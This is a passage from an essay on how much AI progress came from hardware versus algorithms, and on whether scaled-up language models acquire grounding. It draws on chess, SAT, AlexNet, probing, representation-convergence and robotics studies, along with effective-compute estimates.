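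Over a shorter period, hardware speed mattered more. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster in those years, but the old version needed 32 times the computation to match the new one. The faster computer alone closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap. The range reflects two ways of measuring the gap, since ratings from games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate improvement. Hippke tested only fast games of about half a minute.

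In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. As an example of the third, older chess programs need about six times the computation for each extra half-move, even with the best possible alpha–beta pruning. Newer programs need less than twice the computation because they look less deeply at moves that seem bad, though this means they occasionally miss something. A thousandfold speed-up therefore gives older programs about four more half-moves and newer ones at least ten.

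An experiment outside chess shows how much this matters. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used the satisfiability problem, or SAT: given a logical formula, find values of true and false for its variables that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist. Programs that solve it have many uses in industry. They gave three old and three new programs 200 such problems, with 15 minutes for each, on computers from 1999 and 2019. These are the results of the best program in each group:

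| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 73 solved | 93 solved |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 106 solved | 195 solved |

New software on the old computer solved 106 problems, and old software on the new computer solved 93. Upgrading both added 122 problems to the original total, but hardware's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. Adding the new computer first gains 20 problems, or 16% of the total gain. Adding it after the new software gains 89, or 73%. Separately, the two changes add 20 and 33 problems. The other 69 required both, so hardware has no fixed share of the gain.

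Old programs also differed greatly in how much they gained from speed. On the faster computer, Grasp, from 1996, solved 76 problems instead of 73, while siege, from 2003, solved 93 instead of 37. The problems came from contests in 2009 and 2012, which probably favoured the newer programs. Fichte and colleagues chose only programs that work on one calculation at a time, so the programs could not use the 2019 computer's full power.

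### Measuring several fields at once

Grace looked at Boolean satisfiability (SAT), chess, Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and industrial planning problems, and machine learning. In many of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and roughly half of that came from hardware, though Grace called the estimates for hardware "very noisy".

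Grace also warned that people tend to report the algorithms that improved fastest. In contests on fixed hardware, SAT programs improved by 5% to 15% a year. But one researcher's examples, picked to illustrate progress, included a problem that took a 1994 program 311 seconds and a 1996 program 0.02 seconds. Two years of hardware progress could not have made it 15,000 times faster, so the gain certainly came from a better method, even if it was not a typical one. AI Impacts, a research group that summarizes Grace's findings, cautions that they predate the faster progress in machine learning after 2013.

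Thompson and colleagues gave computing power a larger role. In five fields, they compared performance with the computing power people used:

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
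| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Drilling for oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The protein result is based on only five programs, because almost nobody had reported how much computation they used. The oil result covers one company and is adjusted for a trend of wells getting harder to find.

The last column has a deeper problem, which is that any two things that rise steadily for decades will seem to explain each other. In the paper's data, the calendar year explains 98% of the variation in the American weather service's computing power. Anything else that improved steadily over the period, such as satellites or the equations in the models, would therefore match the forecasts about as well. The paper also states that its share for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use that power,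 which are Christiano's third part.

Thompson and colleagues' better argument for causation comes from experiments in the fields they study. To test whether a faster computer would help, the weather service lets a forecast run for longer than usual, say two hours instead of one. The program stays the same, so any improvement must come from the extra computation. Such tests establish that computing power helped, but not that it accounted for 94% of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues add that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would hardly have done for no benefit.

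Go is the field where computing power explains least, and its history suggests why. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it. This new method could use a great deal of computation, so it gave people a reason to use more hardware. In 2008 the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers.

The chess estimates now look less contradictory than they first seem:

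| Comparison | Period | Share for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, ratings against positions searched | 1957–2019 | 88%, including software that suits faster machines |
| Grace, several rating lists | about four decades to 2013 | about half |
| Hippke, two versions of Stockfish | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | mid-1990s to 2020 | 23%, with the old program unchanged |

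The highest figure includes the contribution of software suited to faster machines in hardware's share, while the lowest comes from running an old program on a new machine much faster than it was designed for. The figures also differ partly because, over longer periods, each further doubling of speed helps an old program less.

### AlexNet and the long wait for neural networks

Neural networks are the most important case for today's AI and the hardest to interpret. Hooker blamed unsuitable computers for much of the delay in accepting neural networks.

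The closest thing to a test of an old method on new hardware came in 2010, when Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained large, plain networks, without convolution, to read handwritten digits. They used ordinary backpropagation, which was over twenty years old, with graphics cards and many distorted copies of the training images. Their error rate of 0.35% was the best result on that digit-reading test at the time. The distorted copies were extra data, but a computer had made them, so speed helped there too.

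Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. Contestants had about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection, and their programs could make five guesses for each test picture. A combination of the Toronto networks failed on 15.3% of the pictures, and a single network on 18.2%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, failed on 26.2%.

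A large dataset was not enough by itself. The runner-up had the same photographs as AlexNet but did only about as well as the previous year's winner, which had an error rate of 25.8%. AlexNet did need a large dataset, though. It had 60 million weights, and even with 1.2 million photographs the team had to add shifted and mirrored copies to stop it from memorising the training pictures. ImageNet's creators had gathered the photographs from the web and paid people online to check the labels, and nobody could have done either in 1990.

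The method had changed as well. AlexNet's units used a simpler response function, which made a small test network learn about six times faster, and the team randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training to reduce memorising. Hardware also had an effect, since a larger network spread over two graphics processors had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than one with half as many detectors trained on a single processor.

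A rough calculation shows when hardware stopped ruling AlexNet out. Training took five to six days on two processors, each with a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second. If they achieved 30% of that peak, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Using Moravec's figures for older computers, and generously assuming that they ran at full speed, the same training would have taken:

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
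|---|---|---|
| Typical AI computer, 1990 | 10⁶ | 16,000 years |
| Supercomputer, 1990 | 10⁹ | 16 years |
| Fastest supercomputers, 1998 | 10¹² | 6 days |

In 1990 no idea could have made this particular network practical, which is strong evidence for Moravec's view. By 1998 a few machines could have trained it in a week, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, the photographs did not exist in usable form, and nobody had put the method together. Cheap hardware probably mattered most for developing the method, because researchers rarely get a new network right the first time. A hundred trial runs would have occupied one of the world's fastest computers for more than a year and a half, whereas the Toronto team could run its experiments on graphics cards made for video games.

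## Has more computing power produced grounding?

AlexNet learned to recognise zebras and 999 other categories from labelled photographs, which is close to the category learning Harnad proposed in 1990. The language model GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much computation as AlexNet but never processed a picture, so any connection between its words and the world had to come through text. Harnad thinks no such connection exists and that more computation can't create one. Other researchers think predicting enough text produces a kind of grounding, and some of them have tried to measure it.

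### Why Harnad thinks language models are ungrounded

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, which is learning a category by trial and error, from indirect grounding, which is learning it from a description. Indirect grounding works only if the words in the description are already grounded for the learner. A language model has no senses or limbs, so direct grounding is impossible for it. Harnad argues that this rules out indirect grounding too, because the model has no grounded words to start from.

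The model can still help people ground words. Someone who reads ChatGPT's description of an okapi may be able to recognise one, just as they might after reading an encyclopedia entry. The reader has to understand the words in the description for this to work, whether or not the model does.

Harnad doesn't think grounding requires every human sense. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, learned enough categories through touch and movement to acquire language. But he thinks attaching a camera, wheels and arms to a finished language model would give it only a "toy capacity", because a system has to build its grounding from the bottom up, category by category. His standard is a robot that nobody could tell apart from a person over a lifetime, in conversation or in how it deals with the things it talks about.

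Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him. He attributes them to regularities in very large amounts of text that no human reader could notice. Single words don't resemble the things they stand for, but the overall pattern of what people say and leave unsaid may resemble the world a little. For example, people write about cups on tables far more often than about tables on cups. Harnad also points out that when neural networks learn categories, they come to represent members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as less alike. People show a similar effect, and he wonders whether it also occurs when a model learns categories from words alone. He also cites the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some rules of grammar reflect limits on what people can think. If that is right, Harnad suggests, nearly everything people write obeys those limits, and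 a model could learn them from the text.

Harnad calls these ideas hunches and offers no experiments to test them. They do give computing power a role, since finding such patterns takes a great deal of computation. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) wrote that the scale of the training data lets a model mimic the results of grounded understanding. He called this cheating with "a superhuman database of crib notes". On his view, a bigger model will give better answers without being any more grounded.

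That conclusion follows largely from his definition. If grounding is the ability to recognise and handle things, a system without a camera or hands can't have it, however many questions it gets right. This makes his view hard to refute, but also of little use for predicting which questions a language model will get wrong.

### Reference without a body

The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, asked Harnad's question about neural networks, which calculate with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. They found that researchers were using "grounding" for five different things:

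| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | the thing itself | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | sights, sounds and movements | "football" and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | what the other speaker means | two people working out which dog they are discussing |
| Epistemic | stored information | a medical program that looks up a disease |

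They argue that referential grounding is the kind that matters for Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Even a mental image of a football needs something that makes it an image of footballs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, so it would have ample sensorimotor grounding. Yet it would have had no more contact with a football than a language model has, because both learn only from records of people's lives. They conclude that sensorimotor grounding is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

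Some theories of reference hold that an internal state refers to something in the world when two conditions are met. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must have acquired the state because the information was useful. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. This history makes error possible. A neuron that fires when there is no edge is in error because its function is to detect edges, whereas smoke has no function, so smoke without fire isn't an error.

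They argue that text can meet the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still refer to it through a chain of testimony that leads back to someone who has. The condition about history is harder to meet, since a model that only predicts text is right or wrong about words, not uranium. They think fine-tuning on human feedback can meet this condition. Human raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and training then strengthens the internal states that help the model produce true answers.

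Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding?*, though he said he had only skimmed the paper. He agreed that people ground most of their words indirectly, but insisted that the chain must end in something the learner has experienced directly. A person who hears about uranium already knows what metal, weight and illness are. A blind person who learns about colours from sighted people relies on her own experience to understand what they tell her.

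In a 2026 post on the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière conceded that language models differ substantially from biological organisms because they depend completely on people's contact with the world. They do not think this prevents reference. They also stressed that they were not claiming such models understand anything, but understanding is a large part of what Harnad cares about.

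Their account faces two other difficulties. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may favour states that track human opinion rather than the facts. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the 2026 post, also objected that engineers tune simple controllers, such as thermostats, until their internal states guide them to success. If a thermostat has this kind of reference, then it is easy to get and hardly depends on scale. A small model with the right fine-tuning would have it too, although the model would be wrong more often.

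We therefore can't use the philosophical dispute to determine what more computation adds. We can more usefully measure how much of the world's structure a model learns from text, and whether bigger models learn more.

### Directions and colours from a few examples

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a language model that is shown which way is north can work out which way is south, as a person can. They represented small worlds as text grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled each grid with a word such as "left" or "northeast" according to the position of the 1. For colours, they used the three numbers that set the amounts of red, green and blue on a computer. They gave each model some labelled examples, then asked it to name directions or colours missing from those examples.

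Web pages contain many colour tables, so a model might have memorised the answers. To check this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. If the prompt uses "north" for east, then "south" should mean west, and remembering web pages would not help. They also tested worlds with randomly scrambled labels, which left no structure to work out. A model that relies on the relations between the words should do about as well in rotated worlds as in normal ones, and badly in scrambled ones.

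The table shows how often the right word was among a model's three most probable answers:

| Model size and world | Left, right, up, down, etc. | Compass directions | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| 355 million | 24% | 19% | 14% |
| 774 million | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| 1.5 billion | 32% | 21% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 64% | 60% | 34% |
| 175 billion, rotated world | 65% | 61% | 36% |
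| 175 billion, scrambled world | 21% | 9% | 13% |

The largest model, GPT-3, did far better than the others, and rotation barely affected its performance. This is good evidence that it had learned how the words relate to one another and could map those relations onto a new space.

It is weaker evidence that the smaller models had not learned the same pattern. They did badly even on directions that the prompt had taught them. On words such as "left" and "right", the 1.5-billion-parameter model's most probable answer was correct 10% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing among the six words. Small models often gave answers that were not directions at all. Scale may therefore have mainly improved the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which the test requires. GPT-3 also differed from the GPT-2 models in its training text, so size was not the only change.

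The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the colour result as a sign that GPT-3 had learned a colour space, and compares the model's 34% score with a chance level of 13%. But the 13% is GPT-3's score in the scrambled world, and guessing at random among the 367 colour names would have scored close to zero. The marking was generous in accepting "red" for "deep tuscan red", but harsh in rejecting "wine".

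An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), tested models without using prompts. It compared their internal representations of colour words with a colour chart in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The two matched significantly, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this difference with research on how efficiently languages name colours. If that connection is right, the models learned about colour from how people talk about it, including where they do so less precisely.

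### Maps of the world inside a model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places, recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed each name, and fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict latitude and longitude from those numbers. They then tested the probe on places they had not used to fit it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for dates such as the years historical figures died.

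They scored the probes with R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. For places worldwide, the probes on the largest model scored 0.911.

A high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the probe could score well even if the model stored only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probe, then used it to predict the locations of towns in that country. For each town, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

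| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| R², United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| R², New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Error, country included in the probe's training | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Error, country left out | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |

The probes did much better than chance on missing countries, so the models had learned more than a list of countries. But the probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction without getting its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since a model could store larger regions, such as "southern Europe", instead of coordinates.

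Scale helped less than the R² figures suggest. All three models trained on two trillion tokens, so by the usual 6ND rule the largest took about ten times as much compute as the smallest. The extra compute reduced the unexplained variation for places worldwide by about a quarter, from 0.119 to 0.089. The error barely changed on countries left out of the probe's training, which is the harder test of whether a model has a map. The clearest gain was in New York, where most of the places are obscure and a bigger model probably remembers more of them.

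Gurnee and Tegmark also tested the Pythia models, which had trained on only 300 billion tokens, and found a large gap between them and Llama 2. They suspect that the amount of text explains the gap. Learning from more text takes more computation, so computing power may still have been necessary, but it would not have helped without the extra text.

A place name can give away its location by its spelling. A reader who has never heard of a town ending in "-grad" or "-shire" can still guess roughly where it is. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how well a probe could do from the spelling alone, which he calls the floor, and how well it could do with all the available information, the ceiling. The useful figure is how much of the gap the model closes:

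share of the gap = (probe's score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.9 with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, the model has closed 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling. If it scores 0.36 with a floor of 0.3 and the same ceiling, the model has closed less than 9%. Garg estimates that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for places in the world and in the United States, and suspects that the New York result may come from the wording of the names. His test therefore weakens the evidence for the two larger maps but doesn't eliminate it. The New York result, which improved most with scale, is the most doubtful of the three.

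### Vision and language models that grow alike

If text and pictures both reflect the same world, models that learn from them separately might end up organising it in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening, and that the similarity increases as models get larger. (The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.)

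Huh and colleagues' test used about a thousand captioned pictures. For a photograph of a harbour, for example, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are on the second list. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Larger language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

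*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examines this experiment, explains why it matters. If the kind of data makes no difference in the end, developers might as well use text, which is the most convenient. The test also gets harder as the number of pictures grows. Among a thousand varied pictures, the harbour's closest neighbours may be anything with boats in it. Among a million, they would be other harbours seen from the same angle, which captions rarely mention.

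Two models can represent the same things as similar but differ on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision and language models for both kinds of agreement. The models converged on which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection. When the test required closer agreement on the distances between items, the match was much weaker and improved less and less as models grew. More computation therefore seems to bring text models closer to the rough layout of the visual world, but the trend gives less reason to expect them to recover its exact distances.

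Scale may also be an inefficient way to get this agreement. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied networks that predict abstract descriptions, the kind LeCun favours. They proved that such networks, trained separately on pictures and on text, will learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training example pairs two observations of the same scene. They argue that predicting the next word is a poor version of this method, because two parts of a document often describe different things. That would explain why ordinary language models need so much scale before their representations agree with those of vision models.

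They then matched their text network to a vision network without using any picture–caption pairs. The right label was among the top five guesses for 64% of pictures from 100 categories, compared with 56% for the best published result using language models of up to 8 billion parameters. LeCun has promoted this type of network for years and runs a company, AMI Labs, that is developing it, so independent tests would be useful. If the result holds, better-chosen training examples can replace much of the computation.

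All these comparisons are correlations, and two networks might look alike without using the shared structure in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an intervention that took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a particular word, rotated it to fit a model that handles both pictures and text, and added it to one part of an image. The second model then reported seeing the object named by that word, but only in that part of the image. This is much stronger evidence that the two models use similar representations. However, models that describe pictures usually contain a language model, so some of the similarity may have come from both models learning from text.

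None of this would persuade Harnad, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that similar structure isn't enough to establish reference. With enough freedom to choose the mapping, one can match almost any two collections. Patel and Pavlick drew the more practical conclusion that if a text model already has roughly the right structure, a small amount of contact with the world may be enough to ground it.

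### Robots and learned simulators

Robots can test that idea. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model that only sends commands to a separate robot controller from a model that learns from seeing and acting together. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Training keeps internal states that help the robot succeed, so the two philosophers find it easier to say that those states refer to things. Harnad might still object that many such models begin with text and pictures and add movement afterwards. But he has written that a language model "would have a shot at it" if it were an autonomous robot that could learn to recognise and handle the things its words refer to.

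Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows how much a robot can gain from web data. The team trained networks on the same robot demonstrations and tested them with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A network with 5 billion parameters succeeded in 9% of trials when trained on the demonstrations alone, and in 42% when first trained on text and pictures from the web. When web data was also mixed into the robot training, it succeeded in 44%, and a network with 55 billion parameters trained the same way reached 63%.

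This supports Patel and Pavlick's suggestion and is some of the best evidence that computation used on text and pictures can reduce how much physical experience a machine needs. It doesn't show that physical experience is unnecessary, since RT-2 could apply its existing movements to new objects but did not learn new movements from web data.

The larger network was also slow. Even with chips in a data centre, it could choose only one to three actions a second, while the smaller one managed about five. These speeds are enough for moving a cup but too slow for catching one. In 2024 Physical Intelligence's π0 used a network of about 3 billion parameters to produce short sequences of movements, at up to 50 movements a second. This makes the motion smooth, but the robot can't respond to anything unexpected until it plans the next sequence. Faster chips would help here, as Moravec expected, because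 a robot could then run a bigger model without reacting more slowly.

Robot data are harder to increase. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot activity, which would take one robot almost 14 months of continuous work. The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and tested the programs trained on them in over 15,000 trials. As the researchers added rooms and objects, performance in new places improved roughly as a power law, the same general kind of curve as in language models. More demonstrations in the same room with the same object soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied data on two tasks to train programs that succeeded about 90% of the time in new surroundings.

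A learned simulator, or world model, a modern version of the predictive model that Hibbard thought brains build, could provide experience more cheaply. Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from video to generate scenes that respond to a player's actions. Its prediction error fell steadily as the team enlarged the network from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. By August 2025, its successor Genie 3 could generate scenes in real time at 24 frames a second, but they stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Even when a scene looks right, its physics may be wrong. For example, a robot won't learn how firmly to grip a cup if the simulated cup never slips.

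Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, combined a simulator with a real robot arm. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, it predicted the results of many possible actions and picked the action whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. It worked in laboratories where no training recordings had been made. But it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and a rival method based on Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates full video, took about four minutes.

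Different systems therefore have different limits. V-JEPA 2 needed little robot data but would have to plan more than a hundred times faster to make ten decisions a second. A program that copies demonstrations can react quickly, but it needs someone to demonstrate each skill in varied surroundings. More computing power would help robots that plan more than robots that copy, unless simulators become accurate enough to supply the demonstrations.

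### Solved, unnecessary or unsolved

People who disagree about whether language models are grounded often have different requirements in mind. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with an audit. One criterion is whether the system itself contains the mechanism that gives its symbols meaning and acquired it through learning or evolution. Another is whether the system's internal states reliably correspond to what they are supposed to represent. A language model might do well on one criterion and badly on another.

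The claim that scale has solved grounding is plausible only for parts of that correspondence. GPT-3 handled rotated directions that smaller models could not, and larger language models resemble vision models more closely. But the error on missing countries hardly fell as models grew, and the agreement on distances levels off. If reference requires a history of learning to get facts right, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, then scale alone doesn't produce reference either, because fine-tuning provides much of that history.

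The evidence better supports the view that many tasks never needed grounding in Harnad's sense. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They expected it to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, since it had never encountered a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often give plausible replies to such questions. A plausible reply doesn't show that the catapult would work, but Bender and Koller had predicted that learning from text alone would not produce even a plausible reply. Hibbard, too, had expected a language program to need connections to most of the brain's other processes.

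Harnad can accept these results. He allowed in 1990 that an engineer might not need grounding, and in *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding* he again distinguished a tool's usefulness from the capacity to understand and mean something. He thereby keeps his theory of meaning but gives up the idea that a machine would have to be grounded before it could use language well, which is a large concession about what machines can do. It also helps the case for computing power, because much of what seemed to require a body turned out to require a lot of text and the means to process it.

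The remaining possibility is that models still lack grounding and that this makes them unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested this by describing where objects stood in a room and asking models for their coordinates, first with the usual compass directions and then with the axes swapped or rotated. A separate question checked whether the model had understood the new directions. Across the paper's tasks, the models of the time did better than chance under the changed rules but much worse than under the familiar ones. GPT-3's success with rotated worlds therefore did not mean that language models could reliably reason with new directions.

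Language models probably generalise more reliably than they did, since GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3, although only in small, tidy environments. Unreliable generalisation is also weak evidence that a model lacks grounding, because systems trained on more than text have the same problem. The network in Brooks's example had learned from pictures of real signs but mistook a taped stop sign for a speed limit sign, and robots that learn by acting still struggle in unfamiliar rooms. Showing that the lack of a body is to blame would require training two models with similar amounts of computation, one on text alone and one that also acts, and finding that the text model fails more often on questions new to both.

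## How much progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms?

AI companies usually improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers measure a better method by how much extra compute the old method would have needed to perform as well.

### Effective compute

If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a company that adopts it can do what would once have taken three times as many chips. Researchers call this larger, imaginary budget effective compute:

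effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year

Suppose physical compute grows 4 times in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times. To divide the credit, researchers use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

compute's share = log 4 ÷ log 12 = 56%

algorithms' share = log 3 ÷ log 12 = 44%

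Dividing the gain by subtraction would make the answer depend on which change came first. Suppose hardware contributes a factor of 4 and algorithms a factor of 3. If hardware improves first, the total rises from 1 to 4 and then to 12, so algorithms account for 8 of the 11 units gained. If algorithms improve first, the total rises from 1 to 3, and they account for only 2.

Logarithms don't solve the problem when the result is a test score rather than an amount of compute, so researchers often use Shapley values. This method from game theory adds the improvements in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues, the newer computer added 20 or 89 solved problems, depending on the order. Its average contribution is therefore 54.5 of the 122 additional problems solved, or 45%.

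The formula for effective compute also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. For years, most estimates relied on this assumption.

### Estimates for image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. Algorithmic efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

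The gain would have been 30 instead of 44 if AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. The method leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because it measures progress only after some program has reached the chosen accuracy. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown thought they had probably underestimated algorithmic progress.

The choice of target accuracy matters even more. A somewhat bigger version of an old network can reach an easy target, so newer methods seem to add little. The old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so newer methods seem to explain almost all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that this choice could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

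Erdil and Besiroglu's "Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" (2022) fitted a formula to the results of more than a hundred published networks, with compute, the number of training images and the year as inputs. It counted the improvement explained by the year as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. Using Shapley values to divide the credit, the paper attributed 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 (2015) to better algorithms. For the improvement from AlexNet to a large vision transformer, it attributed 44% to algorithms, 44% to compute and the rest to extra training images.

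### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues but let each parameter and training token count for more every year. For example, once parameters had become twice as efficient, a model with a billion of them would count as having two billion. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

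At this rate, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion times. Physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A separate analysis using Shapley values attributed 60% to 95% of progress to compute. Ho and colleagues warned that no two models in their data differed in efficiency by anything close to 22,000 times. Nobody had trained a 2014 design at 2023 scale to check the estimate.

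*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raised a more basic problem. The fit treats all laboratories as equally skilled in any given year. If a laboratory with a better recipe also decides to train bigger models, the data can't show whether the size or the recipe lowered the loss. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 paper's lead authors, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower.

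Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests into one scale of capability. Its main method estimated that efficiency rose sixfold per year, and two alternative methods gave tenfold and twentyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell.

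A few unusual models can dominate such a calculation. A reader of the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Any competent successor would therefore look like a huge advance. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

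| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | accuracy on photographs | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Ho and colleagues | prediction of text | about 3× (1.5× to 64× with updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | combined score on many tests | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | combined score on many tests | 16× to 60× |

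Many people say that better algorithms make language models three or four times more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources for this figure: Ho and colleagues, a guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). But their agreement is partly a coincidence, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributed a factor of about 3 to algorithms after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

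Ho's own best guess for algorithmic progress is now 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In the worked example, with compute still growing 4 times a year, that range would put algorithms' share between 33% and 74%, so these estimates can't establish whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

### Removing innovations one at a time

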